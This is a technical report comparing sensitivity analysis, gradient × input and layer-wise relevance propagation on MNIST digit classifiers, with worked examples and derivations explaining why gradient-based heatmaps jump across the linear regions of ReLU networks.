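# Testing attribution methods on digits and characters for continuity and selectivity

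## The two tests and the attribution methods they compare

An attribution method scores each input feature of a machine learning model for its part in one of the model's outputs. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the scores can be drawn as a heatmap. Different methods often give different scores for the same image and model. The tutorial *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes two properties for comparing them. Continuity means that the scores are nearly the same for nearly identical inputs. Selectivity means that removing the highest-scored features makes the output fall quickly.

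When a neural network correctly labels a handwritten "2", sensitivity analysis, gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) give three different heatmaps of the pixels that led to the label. Montavon and colleagues compared the methods on a convolutional network trained to read digits. They found the sensitivity heatmaps scattered and poorly focused on the features that matter for the class. Gradient × input gave more complete heatmaps, but 38% of the total relevance was negative, meaning that it counted against the correct digit. They judged this far higher than the share of pixels that actually count against it. LRP placed most of its relevance along the contours of the digits, with only a few pixels counting against the correct digit.

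The dataset has one label per image and no correct pixel scores to check a heatmap against. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) decided against treating the pen strokes as the right answer, because blank pixels turned out to matter. Part of the evidence for a "4" was the empty space at its top, where a stroke would close the loop and make a "9". When they inverted the highest-scored blank pixels of "3"s, the output for "3" dropped quickly. A stroke mask would have penalised a heatmap for finding those pixels. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) add that a heatmap covering the whole of a "3" is not much use, since it leaves out what distinguishes the digit from an "8" or a "9". They also warn against relying on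 human intuition, because a heatmap is about the classifier, which may use features that no person would.

Formal requirements, such as that all scores be non-negative and add up to the network's output, aren't enough to identify a good explanation either. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that two absurd heatmaps meet both conditions, one that spreads the output evenly over all pixels and one that gives all of it to the first pixel. Attribution methods therefore have to be tested by changing the image and watching how the scores behave.

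### The digits and the network

The dataset is MNIST. In *THE MNIST DATABASE*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges provide 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each labelled from 0 to 9. They scaled each digit to fit a 20 × 20 pixel box and placed its centre of mass at the centre of a 28 × 28 pixel image. This leaves a blank margin, which is useful for a test that slides the digit sideways.

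Pixel values run from 0 to 255, with 0 for the background. LeCun and colleagues treat the background as white, while the 2017 tutorial draws it black, as does this report. The colour is only cosmetic, but the background's numerical value matters because some attribution methods multiply by the pixel value and so always give a pixel of 0 a score of 0. Bach and colleagues rescaled their digits to run from −1 for background to 1 for ink, partly so that the network would also base evidence on blank pixels.

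The networks in question consist of layers of ReLU units. Unit $k$ takes the activations $a_j$ of the layer below, weights them, adds a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$a_k = \max\Big(0, \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big).$$

The last layer has one output per class. The class score $f(x)$ is the output for the class under study, here "2", before softmax converts all ten outputs into probabilities. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists the partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measure how fast the score changes as each pixel $i$ gets brighter. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all of them in one backward pass. A linear region is a set of images for which the same ReLU units are active. Within it, $f$ is a linear function of the pixels and its gradient is constant. The gradient can jump at the region's border, and these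 jumps cause the problems with continuity.

### Explaining a score and explaining its variation

Sensitivity analysis sets the relevance of a pixel to its squared partial derivative:

$$R_i(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2, \qquad \sum_i R_i(x) = \|\nabla f(x)\|^2.$$

The total relevance is the squared length of the gradient, so it depends on how steeply the score changes around the image, not on how high the score is. If the function is flat around an image of a "2", the pixels receive almost no relevance even if the network gives it a very high score. Squaring also removes the sign, so the result doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score.

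In the preprint of their tutorial, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) explain the difference using a car detector. Sensitivity analysis answers the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", but people usually want to know what makes it a car. Similarly, for the digit, sensitivity analysis shows what would change the score for "2" rather than what makes up that score.

Gradient × input is an attempt at the question of what makes up the score. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero, and reports that the multiplication substantially improves on plain gradient maps. The tutorial's name for it, simple Taylor decomposition, comes from the derivation. Pick a root point $\tilde{x}$, an image for which $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, and expand $f$ around it. The first-order term for pixel $i$ is its relevance:

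$$R_i(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} \cdot (x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

In a ReLU network without biases, dimming the whole image by some factor dims the score by the same factor and switches no unit on or off. So an almost black copy of the image has a score of almost zero, lies in the same linear region as the original, and has the same gradient. Taking that copy as the root point gives

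$$R_i(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \cdot x_i, \qquad \sum_i R_i(x) = f(x).$$

The relevances add up to exactly $f(x)$ only when there are no biases. With biases, the score in a linear region is $\nabla f(x) \cdot x + c$, where $c$ is the contribution of the biases, so the relevances add up to $f(x) - c$.

A black image is a reasonable neutral point for MNIST. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) suggests it as the reference for DeepLIFT, a related method, because MNIST backgrounds are all black. But a black image is very far from any actual "2", and Montavon and colleagues blame the surplus of negative relevance on that distance. A nearer root would be better, but they note that one may not exist.

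Bach and colleagues designed LRP around a conservation rule, and it doesn't require choosing a root point for the network as a whole. It starts with the class score at the output and moves backward, with every unit passing to the layer below exactly the amount it received. The preprint compares this to current flowing into and out of a node in a circuit. The pixel scores therefore add up to $f(x)$ whether or not the network has biases, apart from small losses if the implementation adds terms to avoid dividing by zero.

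Conservation fixes the total, and a propagation rule has to fix the shares. In the hidden layers, deep Taylor LRP divides the relevance $R_k$ of a unit among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}\, R_k,$$

where $w_{jk}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. A lower unit earns relevance by being active and by having pushed the upper unit up. Units that pushed it down get nothing.

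A linear model with two inputs shows how the methods can disagree. Let $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 4)$, which gives a score of 7. The partial derivatives are 3 and 1. Sensitivity analysis squares them to get 9 and 1, so it ranks $x_1$ far above $x_2$. Gradient × input gives $3 \cdot 1 = 3$ and $1 \cdot 4 = 4$, so it ranks $x_2$ higher. LRP also gives 3 and 4, since $x_1$ contributed 3/7 of the score and $x_2$ contributed 4/7. Both rankings are valid, because a small change to $x_1$ would change the score three times as much as an equal change to $x_2$, but $x_2$ contributed more of the 7.

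Now set the second weight to $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. The score drops to 1, and gradient × input and LRP no longer agree.

| Method | $3x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 4), score 7 | $3x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$ at (1, 4), score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 9 and 1, sum 10 | 9 and 0.25, sum 9.25 |
| Gradient × input | 3 and 4, sum 7 | 3 and −2, sum 1 |
| Deep Taylor LRP (hidden-layer rule) | 3 and 4, sum 7 | 1 and 0, sum 1 |

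Gradient × input gives $x_2$ a negative score because it lowered the output. The positive-share rule gives $x_2$ a score of zero and reduces the score of $x_1$ so that the scores add up to the total. For a linear model, sensitivity analysis gives the same scores for every input, so $x_2$ gets the same score even when it is zero and contributes nothing.

### Running the LRP rule

Montavon and colleagues break the positive-share rule into four steps, which software repeats for each layer from the top down. Take the inputs $(1, 4)$ again, with two ReLU units above them. Unit A has weights 3 and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, so its activation is 1. Unit B has weights 1 and 1, so its activation is 5. The output adds the two and equals 6, and the rule gives A a relevance of 1 and B a relevance of 5. The step down to the inputs then goes like this:

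1. Run the layer forward with positive weights only and no biases, $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk}^+$. A gets 3 and B gets 5.
2. Divide each unit's relevance by that number, $s_k = R_k / z_k$. A gets 1/3 and B gets 1.
3. Send the quotients backward through the same positive weights, $c_j = \sum_k w_{jk}^+ s_k$. The first input gets $3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} + 1 = 2$ and the second gets 1.
4. Multiply by the activations, $R_j = a_j c_j$. The relevances are 2 and 4.

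They add up to 6, as they should. Gradient × input also adds up to 6 here, but the shares are reversed, since the gradient is $(4, \tfrac{1}{2})$ and the relevances are 4 and 2. So two methods can explain the same quantity and conserve the same total, yet rank the inputs differently. The two tests are most interesting for comparisons like this one, because a difference between sensitivity analysis and LRP might only reflect that they explain different things.

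The steps take little computation. Forward and backward passes through a layer are standard operations in neural network libraries, and Montavon and colleagues estimate that the rule takes about as much computation as three forward passes, counting the original one.

"Deep Taylor" refers to a justification of the rule by Montavon and colleagues in the 2015 paper. They treat the relevance of one unit as a function of the activations just below it. They reduce the inputs that excite the unit, all in the same proportion, until it switches off, and use that point as the root of a Taylor expansion. The first-order terms are exactly the positive shares. A small expansion at every unit, each with a nearby root, replaces a single expansion with a distant root. The derivation assumes that biases are zero or negative and that each unit's relevance is its activation times a constant, although below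 the top layers that factor is only approximately constant. The rule still runs on a network that breaks these assumptions, but its Taylor interpretation becomes weaker.

Pixels need a rule of their own, because they range between a lowest value $l_i$ and a highest value $h_i$. The relevance of a first-layer unit $j$ goes to the pixels in proportion to

$$x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^- ,$$

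with $w_{ij}^-$ the negative part of the weight. For a black pixel with $x_i = l_i = 0$ this comes to $-h_i w_{ij}^-$, which is positive whenever the weight is negative. A blank pixel thus earns relevance for not having ink where ink would have hurt. Gradient × input can't give it any. On digits, where the gap in a "4" is real evidence, that is a substantive advantage for LRP, and it depends on storing the background as zero.

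One variant of LRP comes up often enough to need a name. Write $p_{jk}$ for the positive share from before, the part of the upward push on unit $k$ that came from unit $j$, and $n_{jk}$ for the part of the downward push that came from it. The αβ-rule multiplies the first by $\alpha$ and subtracts $\beta$ times the second:

$$R_j = \sum_k (\alpha\, p_{jk} - \beta\, n_{jk})\, R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

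With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the LRP-αβ rule is the same as the positive-share rule. LRP-α2β1 sets $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, which lets some pixels count against the class. On the MNIST network, Montavon and colleagues found no negative relevance at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 2$ they found 5%, in plausible places such as the broken upper loop of an "8". At $\alpha = 3$ they found 30%, and its placement looked random. They recommend the deep Taylor rules as the default, and LRP-α2β1 when the heatmap is too diffuse or needs to show negative evidence. For these digits they preferred LRP-α2β1, apparently because of how the heatmaps looked.

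### Where the tests came from

The selectivity test began as pixel-flipping, in the 2015 paper that introduced LRP. Bach and colleagues took the 1,011 "3"s and 983 "4"s of the MNIST test set, inverted pixels in order of their LRP scores, and recorded the network's output. The output fell sharply when they inverted the highest-scored pixels first, and only slowly when they began with pixels scored near zero. They called the analysis semi-quantitative, which seems fair because it compared LRP scores with each other and involved no rival method.

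Samek and colleagues observed that the field had no objective measure of heatmap quality, and they used the procedure to compare attribution methods. They extended it to colour photographs by scrambling small patches instead of inverting single pixels. LRP outperformed sensitivity analysis and deconvolution, an older backward-pass method, on all three photo collections. On one of them, sensitivity analysis did worse than scrambling patches in random order. They acknowledge that sensitivity analysis targets a slightly different problem, so its poor results partly reflect a mismatch between the method and the test.

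The 2017 tutorial tested for continuity as well as selectivity, using one MNIST network for both. It scored continuity as the largest ratio of change in relevance to change in input. Later work tends to credit the tutorial with both tests, although the tutorial itself cites earlier work by Bach and by Samek for selectivity. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024), for example, cites the tutorial for both tests. It also describes a study in which Nigri and colleagues slightly perturbed 50 brain images and averaged the distance between the explanations before and after.

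Montavon, Samek and Müller all co-wrote the original LRP paper, and LRP does best on both tests in their tutorial. They describe their survey as naturally somewhat biased towards their own view. Bach and colleagues admit that digits mildly favour their method, since a network can learn digits well and probably learns something close to what people see in them. In response to the worry that the test is rigged, Samek and colleagues note that the perturbation procedure doesn't use relevance conservation. They are right, and the same is true of the continuity score, so anyone can compute either score for any attribution method. But LRP's developers chose the tests, data and network, and those choices could still favour LRP, so results from other groups and on other images deserve extra weight.

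## Why gradient explanations jump in a ReLU network

Sensitivity analysis and gradient × input both compute their scores from the gradient. In a ReLU network, the class score changes continuously with the image, but the gradient changes only in jumps. Gradient methods do worse on a continuity test when there are more or larger jumps between two similar images.

### Linear pieces and their borders

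A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. Both steps are continuous and piecewise linear, with the only kink at zero. Connecting units preserves these properties, so the whole network is also continuous and piecewise linear. A small enough change to the image therefore changes the class score only a little.

To see what happens to the gradient, take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and output weights $v$. For a given image, let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Then

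$$f(x) = v^\top D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1\, x + c, \qquad \nabla f(x)^\top = v^\top D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1,$$

where $c$ collects the biases. Within a linear region no unit switches, so $D_1$ and $D_2$ stay the same and so does the gradient. At the border a unit switches on or off, and one diagonal entry changes between 0 and 1. The gradient then changes by a fixed amount, no matter how small the step across the border was. The score itself doesn't jump, because the unit's output is zero at the moment it switches.

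Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, give the size of the jump along a line as the jump in the unit's own slope multiplied by the rate at which the network's output changes with that unit's activation. If the unit's slope goes from 0 to 2 and the layers above multiply its activation by 3, the slope of the class score jumps by 6. A unit with no active path to the output causes no jump.

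Sensitivity scores are therefore constant within each region and jump at the borders. Gradient × input scores follow $R_i = g_i x_i$, where $g_i$ is the partial derivative in the region, so they vary linearly within a region and jump at a border by $x_i$ times the jump in $g_i$. A pixel with the value 0 always gets a score of 0, so on digits with a background of 0 these scores can jump only at ink pixels, while sensitivity scores can jump anywhere in the image.

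In a network without biases, the gradient × input scores add up to $f(x)$ on both sides of a border between linear regions. Since $f$ is continuous, the jumps in the individual pixels' scores must cancel at the border. A plot of the total relevance would therefore show no jump, even if the heatmap changed abruptly.

*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) separately measures how strongly the output responds to a perturbation within a linear region and how often the region changes along a closed path that stays close to the data. The changes of region matter far more for a continuity test of gradient methods, and a function of two inputs is enough to show this.

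### The maximum of two inputs

Montavon and colleagues illustrate the problem with $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ for non-negative inputs. They build it from three hidden ReLU units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2),$$

$$f = \max\big(0, \tfrac{1}{2}h_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3\big).$$

When $x_1$ is larger, $h_2$ is off and the other two contribute $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) = x_1$. When $x_2$ is larger, $h_1$ is off and the result is $x_2$. The line $x_1 = x_2$ separates these two linear regions.

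The gradient is $(1, 0)$ when $x_1 > x_2$ and $(0, 1)$ when $x_2 > x_1$. Sensitivity analysis squares these values, which leaves them unchanged. Gradient × input gives $(x_1, 0)$ in the first case and $(0, x_2)$ in the second. Both methods therefore assign the whole score to the larger input, even if it is only slightly larger.

Deep Taylor LRP takes two steps. Suppose $x_1 > x_2$, so the output has a relevance of $x_1$ to pass down. All three output weights are $+\tfrac{1}{2}$, so $h_1$ receives $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_3$ receives $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2)$. The only positive weight into $h_1$ comes from $x_1$, so all of its relevance goes there. Both inputs feed $h_3$ with a weight of 1, so its relevance splits in the proportion $x_1 : x_2$, which gives $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}x_2$. Adding up what each input received,

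$$R(x) = \Big(\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1,\ \tfrac{1}{2}x_2\Big) = \Big(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2,\ \tfrac{1}{2}x_2\Big).$$

By symmetry, the scores on the other side are $(\tfrac{1}{2}x_1,\ x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1)$. The two formulas agree on the border, where each input gets half of the output.

The output is 1.01 at both $(1.01, 1.00)$ and $(1.00, 1.01)$. The L2 (straight-line) distance between these points is $0.01\sqrt{2} \approx 0.0141$. Dividing the L1 norm of the change in relevance, which is the sum of the absolute changes in the scores, by this distance gives the ratio whose maximum is the continuity score. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for $(1.005, 1.00)$ and $(1.00, 1.005)$, which are half as far apart.

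| Method | Relevance at (1.01, 1.00) | Relevance at (1.00, 1.01) | Ratio | Ratio at half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 141 | 283 |
| Gradient × input | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) | 143 | 284 |
| Deep Taylor LRP | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Halving the distance between the two points exactly doubles the ratio for sensitivity analysis, because the change in relevance stays at 2. For gradient × input, the ratio almost doubles, because the change in relevance falls slightly, from 2.02 to 2.01. Neither method has a largest ratio, since a closer pair of points always gives a larger one. Any finite score therefore depends on how close together the tested inputs were.

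For deep Taylor LRP, the ratio stays at $\sqrt{2}$, and no other pair of points gives a larger one. If $x_1$ changes by $d_1$ and $x_2$ by $d_2$ on the side where $x_1$ is larger, the L1 change in relevance is $|d_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}d_2| + |\tfrac{1}{2}d_2|$. For a step of length 1, this reaches its maximum of $\sqrt{2}$ when $d_1$ and $d_2$ are equal and opposite. The other side has the same maximum, and the relevance doesn't jump between the two sides, so the bound holds for every pair of points.

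Inside a region, deep Taylor LRP is the least stable of the three methods. Its ratio there can reach 1.41, compared with at most 1 for gradient × input and exactly 0 for sensitivity analysis. A test that sampled pairs only from the same side of the border would rank deep Taylor LRP last instead of first.

The largest ratio of $\sqrt{2}$ also depends on how the network computes the function. For non-negative inputs, a network can also compute $\max(x_1, x_2)$ as $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, which takes only two hidden units, one of which copies $x_2$. Deep Taylor LRP then gives $(x_1 - x_2,\ x_2)$ when $x_1$ is larger and $(0, x_2)$ when it isn't. These scores are continuous too, but their largest ratio is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, and at $(1, 1)$ they assign all of the relevance to $x_2$, whereas the three-unit network splits it evenly. The gradient methods depend only on the function, so they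 give identical scores for both networks away from the border. LRP avoids the jump by using information about the network's structure, so its scores change if the structure does.

### Why depth makes the jumps worse

With two inputs there was one border to cross, but a deep network may have many between two images. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how quickly the gradients at two inputs stop resembling each other as the inputs move apart, to find out why very deep networks are hard to train. Their model network takes one number and returns one number. It has 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer and keeps its random initial weights. They computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

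With one hidden layer, the derivative looked like a random walk. Each unit that switched on added its weight to the derivative, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it closely resembled white noise, and the derivative at one input barely predicted the derivative at the next, 0.016 away.

Their explanation is a matter of counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network that run only through active units, and each path contributes the product of its weights. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have similar gradients only to the extent that they share active paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that a typical input activates half of the units in each layer, and that a typical pair of inputs activates a quarter of them in common. Half of the units that are active for one input are then also active for the other.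 Over $L$ layers the shared fraction of the paths, and with it the correlation between the gradients, is

$$\frac{1}{2^L}.$$

This is 1/8 for three layers and less than one in ten million for 24.

Two nearly identical images share far more than half of their active units, so the formula exaggerates the problem for a continuity test. The same calculation can be applied to closer pairs, though. If the two images share 95% of the active units in every layer, the correlation is $0.95^L$, which is 0.86 for three layers, 0.29 for 24 and 0.08 for 50. In a deep network, a small difference in which units are active therefore produces a large difference in the gradient. The assumption about how many active units a pair shares also depends on batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales the inputs to each unit across a batch of training examples. When Balduzzi and colleagues left it out, the proportion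 of shared active units rose with depth, so the correlation should fall more slowly than the formula predicts.

Architecture also makes a big difference. A residual network has skip connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the ReLU units. With batch normalisation, the correlation in such a network falls roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $\beta$ scales what each layer adds. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a typical correlation of 0.7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 at $\beta = 1$. They also tested convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In the two-layer networks, the gradients for different photographs had a visible structure. This structure disappeared quickly with depth in the plain networks but was still apparent at 50 layers in the residual ones. Continuity scores for a gradient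 method therefore can't be carried over from one architecture to another.

Balduzzi and colleagues connect shattering to the number of linear regions, which can grow exponentially with depth. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes the underlying result that a deep fully connected network can have exponentially more regions than a shallow one with the same number of parameters. For example, Matus Telgarsky constructed a network that uses $3n + 4$ units to produce a sawtooth function with $2^n$ teeth. With 34 units, it produces 1,024 teeth, and the gradient reverses at the tip of each one.

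That network is very fragile, though. When Hanin and Rolnick added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), most of the teeth vanished. They prove that in a randomly initialised network, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of units. Intuitively, a typical unit's input doesn't swing back and forth enough to cross zero many times, so each unit adds a roughly constant number of borders. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) finds that the typical number of regions also stays well below the maximum throughout training, even on memorisation tasks where more regions would help. Greater depth doesn't always raise the maximum either. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) describes a bottleneck effect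 through which shallow networks can have more regions than deeper ones when the input has many dimensions.

The path count is therefore a better explanation than an exponential number of borders for why deep networks do worse. A single layer of 4,800 units has as many units as 24 layers of 200, so there could be about as many borders between two images in either network. If 5% of the active units again differ in every layer, the correlation between the two gradients is 0.95 in the wide network and 0.29 in the deep one. With half the units active, an active unit in a layer of 200 carries about 1% of the active paths, and one in the layer of 4,800 carries about 0.04%, so each switch changes much more of the gradient in the deep network.

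### Borders in trained networks

Random weights are a convenient assumption, but the networks people explain are trained. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training but left the question open. Later evidence is more about the number and position of the borders between linear regions than about the size of the jumps in the gradient.

Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST to test accuracies of 95–98%. They counted the regions along lines through the origin and a random training image. The count dipped early in training and then recovered, but stayed close to the number of units throughout. Lines through the origin are an odd choice for this purpose because moving along one only brightens or dims the image until it passes through black, and in a network without biases, this doesn't switch any units on or off.

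Their other measurement says more about small changes to an image. The distance from an input to the nearest border is

$$\min_k \frac{|z_k(x)|}{\|\nabla z_k(x)\|},$$

where $z_k$ is the sum that unit $k$ compares with zero, bias included. Hanin and Rolnick averaged this over 10,000 random points with the same mean and variance as the training images, and found it between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of units throughout training. Real training and test images gave similar results. For a network with 192 hidden units, this would put the nearest border 0.002 to 0.008 away. If pixels run from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white moves the image by a distance of 1. Sliding a digit by one pixel changes many pixels at once, so it almost certainly crosses borders.

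Longer training may reduce these jumps. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024), who ran similar experiments, report that Humayun and colleagues found a sharp drop in the number of regions near the data in the last phase of training. The drop coincides with better resistance to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions over only 20 epochs, which may be too few to show a late drop.

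Özkan and Hirsch asked whether training removes borders everywhere or moves them around. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units to separate malignant from benign breast tumours, using 30 measurements per case, and counted how many units switched along straight lines between cases held out from training. They repeated this for ten data splits, with five random initialisations each. Training reduced the count by 24% between malignant cases and by 23% between benign ones, but raised it by 19% between a malignant case and a benign one. The direction of each change was the same in all 50 runs. Along lines between random points unrelated to the data, the count fell by only 4%.

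In a network with three hidden layers, the effect was strongest near the output. The number of switches between malignant cases fell by 8% in the first layer and by 49% in the third. This is the most encouraging result for gradient methods, since two versions of the same "2" belong to the same class, and training seems to remove some of the borders between such inputs. An untrained two-layer network had about 46 switches between two malignant cases, so a reduction of 24% leaves around 35. Nearly all the switches counted also produced a measurable kink in the output. The exact numbers won't transfer to MNIST, because the data are tables of measurements from a single dataset, and two tumours differ more than two positions of a digit do.

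Training thus reduces the number of jumps between similar inputs but does not make the gradient continuous. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image can smooth the remaining jumps. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider some gradient and backpropagation methods so discontinuous that they are unstable in use, which also leaves them open to deliberate manipulation.

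### When LRP is continuous

Montavon and colleagues state that deep Taylor LRP produces continuous explanations. This holds under conditions that ordinary training doesn't guarantee. The risk lies in the division. A unit $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes down

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{z_k^+}\, R_k, \qquad z_k^+ = \sum_{j} a_j w_{jk}^+ .$$

When the summed positive input $z_k^+$ is close to zero, a tiny change in the activations below can greatly change the proportions in which $R_k$ is shared out. This is harmless if $R_k$ is also close to zero, because there is then hardly any relevance to share.

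Biases at or below zero ensure this. Dropping the negative weights and a negative bias can only increase the sum inside the ReLU, so $a_k \le z_k^+$. Suppose the relevance of the unit is at most some constant $C$ times its activation, as it is at the output, where relevance and activation are equal. Then

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} \le a_j w_{jk}^+ \cdot \frac{C a_k}{z_k^+} \le C\, a_j w_{jk}^+ .$$

Each share that unit $j$ receives falls smoothly to zero as its activation $a_j$ does. Summing over $k$ shows that the relevance of unit $j$ is also at most a constant times its activation, so the same argument applies to the next layer down. The slopes also stay finite, though their bound can grow with every layer.

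This argument assumes less than the Taylor interpretation of the rules, which requires a constant positive ratio of relevance to activation, as *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) explains. For continuity, the ratio can vary as long as it stays bounded, but the relevance at the output must not be negative. A class score taken before softmax can fall below zero, and if this happens while the positive input to the output unit is close to zero, the shares can jump.

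Deep Taylor LRP is the most stable of the three methods on $\max(x_1, x_2)$, but it can be the least stable on a single unit with a positive bias. An example is $f(x) = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 + 1)$ for non-negative inputs. At $(0.01, 0)$ the output is 1.01, and $x_1$ supplies all of the positive input, so deep Taylor LRP gives $(1.01, 0)$. At $(0, 0.01)$ it gives $(0, 1.01)$. The ratio is 143, the same as for gradient × input in the earlier example. Here, the whole input range is a single linear region with gradient $(1, 1)$, so gradient × input gives $(0.01, 0)$ and $(0, 0.01)$, a ratio of 1.41. Sensitivity analysis gives $(1, 1)$ at both points, a ratio of 0.

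The jump comes from conservation, which requires the input scores to add up to the full output of 1.01 even though nearly all of it comes from the bias. The rule therefore assigns the entire output to whichever input is slightly active. Adding the bias to the denominator would remove the jump, since the inputs would receive $(0.01, 0)$ and $(0, 0.01)$, but the remaining 1.00 would go to the bias and the input scores would no longer add up to the output. The small constants that software adds to avoid dividing by zero work in the same way but are usually too small to help. With a constant of 0.001 in the denominator, the ratio for these two points is still 130.

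Montavon and colleagues recommend forcing the biases to be zero or negative during training. Someone explaining an existing network can't do this and would have to check its biases instead. On digits, the first layer is fairly safe whatever its biases, because the rule for pixels also credits blank pixels where ink would have lowered the unit's activation. If the background is 0, the rule's denominator approaches zero only when every pixel with a positive weight is black and every pixel with a negative weight is fully bright. A blank patch is far from this unless the unit has almost no negative weights. The units at risk are in the hidden layers, where a unit with a positive bias can be active while nearly everything below it is off. As a digit slides into the part of the image that feeds such a unit, the first lower unit to switch on receives all of the higher unit's relevance.

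The choice of LRP rule matters even more than the biases. Sarpong and Commey list the simplest one as the z-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the signed contributions $a_j w_{jk}$, and they call it numerically unstable near zero. LRP-ε is the same rule with a small constant in the denominator. In a ReLU network without biases, the z-rule gives

$$R_j = a_j \sum_k w_{jk}\, \frac{R_k}{a_k}$$

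for the active units, and the ratio $R_k / a_k$ follows exactly the same recursion as the partial derivative of the output with respect to $a_k$. The result is gradient × input, with all of its jumps. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ the z-rule gives $(x_1, 0)$ when $x_1$ is larger, because the $-\tfrac{1}{2}x_2$ that arrives through $h_1$ cancels the $+\tfrac{1}{2}x_2$ that arrives through $h_3$.

LRP-α2β1 has a similar problem even though it separates positive from negative contributions. Take $f(x) = \max(0, x_3 - x_1 - x_2)$, which has no bias, at the inputs $(0.01, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 0.01, 1)$. The output is 0.99 at both points, and the rule gives $x_3$ twice that, 1.98. It gives the remaining −0.99 to $x_1$ at the first point and to $x_2$ at the second, so the L1 change in relevance is 140 times the L2 distance between the inputs. This happens because the negative contributions sum to nearly zero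 while the relevance doesn't, so a tiny input can receive a large negative share. The guarantee of continuity therefore covers only $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$, and switching to LRP-α2β1 for a less diffuse heatmap loses it.

### Pooling layers

Many convolutional networks have pooling layers, which summarise a small patch of activations in a single number. Max-pooling takes the largest activation, and average-pooling takes the mean. An attribution method needs a rule for dividing the relevance of that number among the activations in the patch.

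Bach and colleagues used a winner-take-all rule for max-pooling, which gives all the relevance to the largest activation. With two activations, this is the $\max(x_1, x_2)$ problem. For a patch with activations $(1.01, 1.00)$ and a relevance of 1.01, the shares are $(1.01, 0)$. If the activations change to $(1.00, 1.01)$, the shares become $(0, 1.01)$, and the ratio of the change in relevance to the change in activations is 143. Backpropagation also sends the whole gradient to the winner, so gradient explanations jump where the winner changes too. The winner changes often when a digit slides across the image, because its strokes move through the pooling patches.

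Montavon and colleagues recommend sharing relevance in proportion to the activations instead:

$$R_j = \frac{a_j}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}}\, R_k .$$

In the same patch, the shares are now about $(0.508, 0.502)$, and swapping the activations swaps the shares. The ratio is 0.71. The division is also safe when all the activations are close to zero, because the largest activation in a patch can't exceed their sum. Non-positive biases ensure the same inequality for ordinary units.

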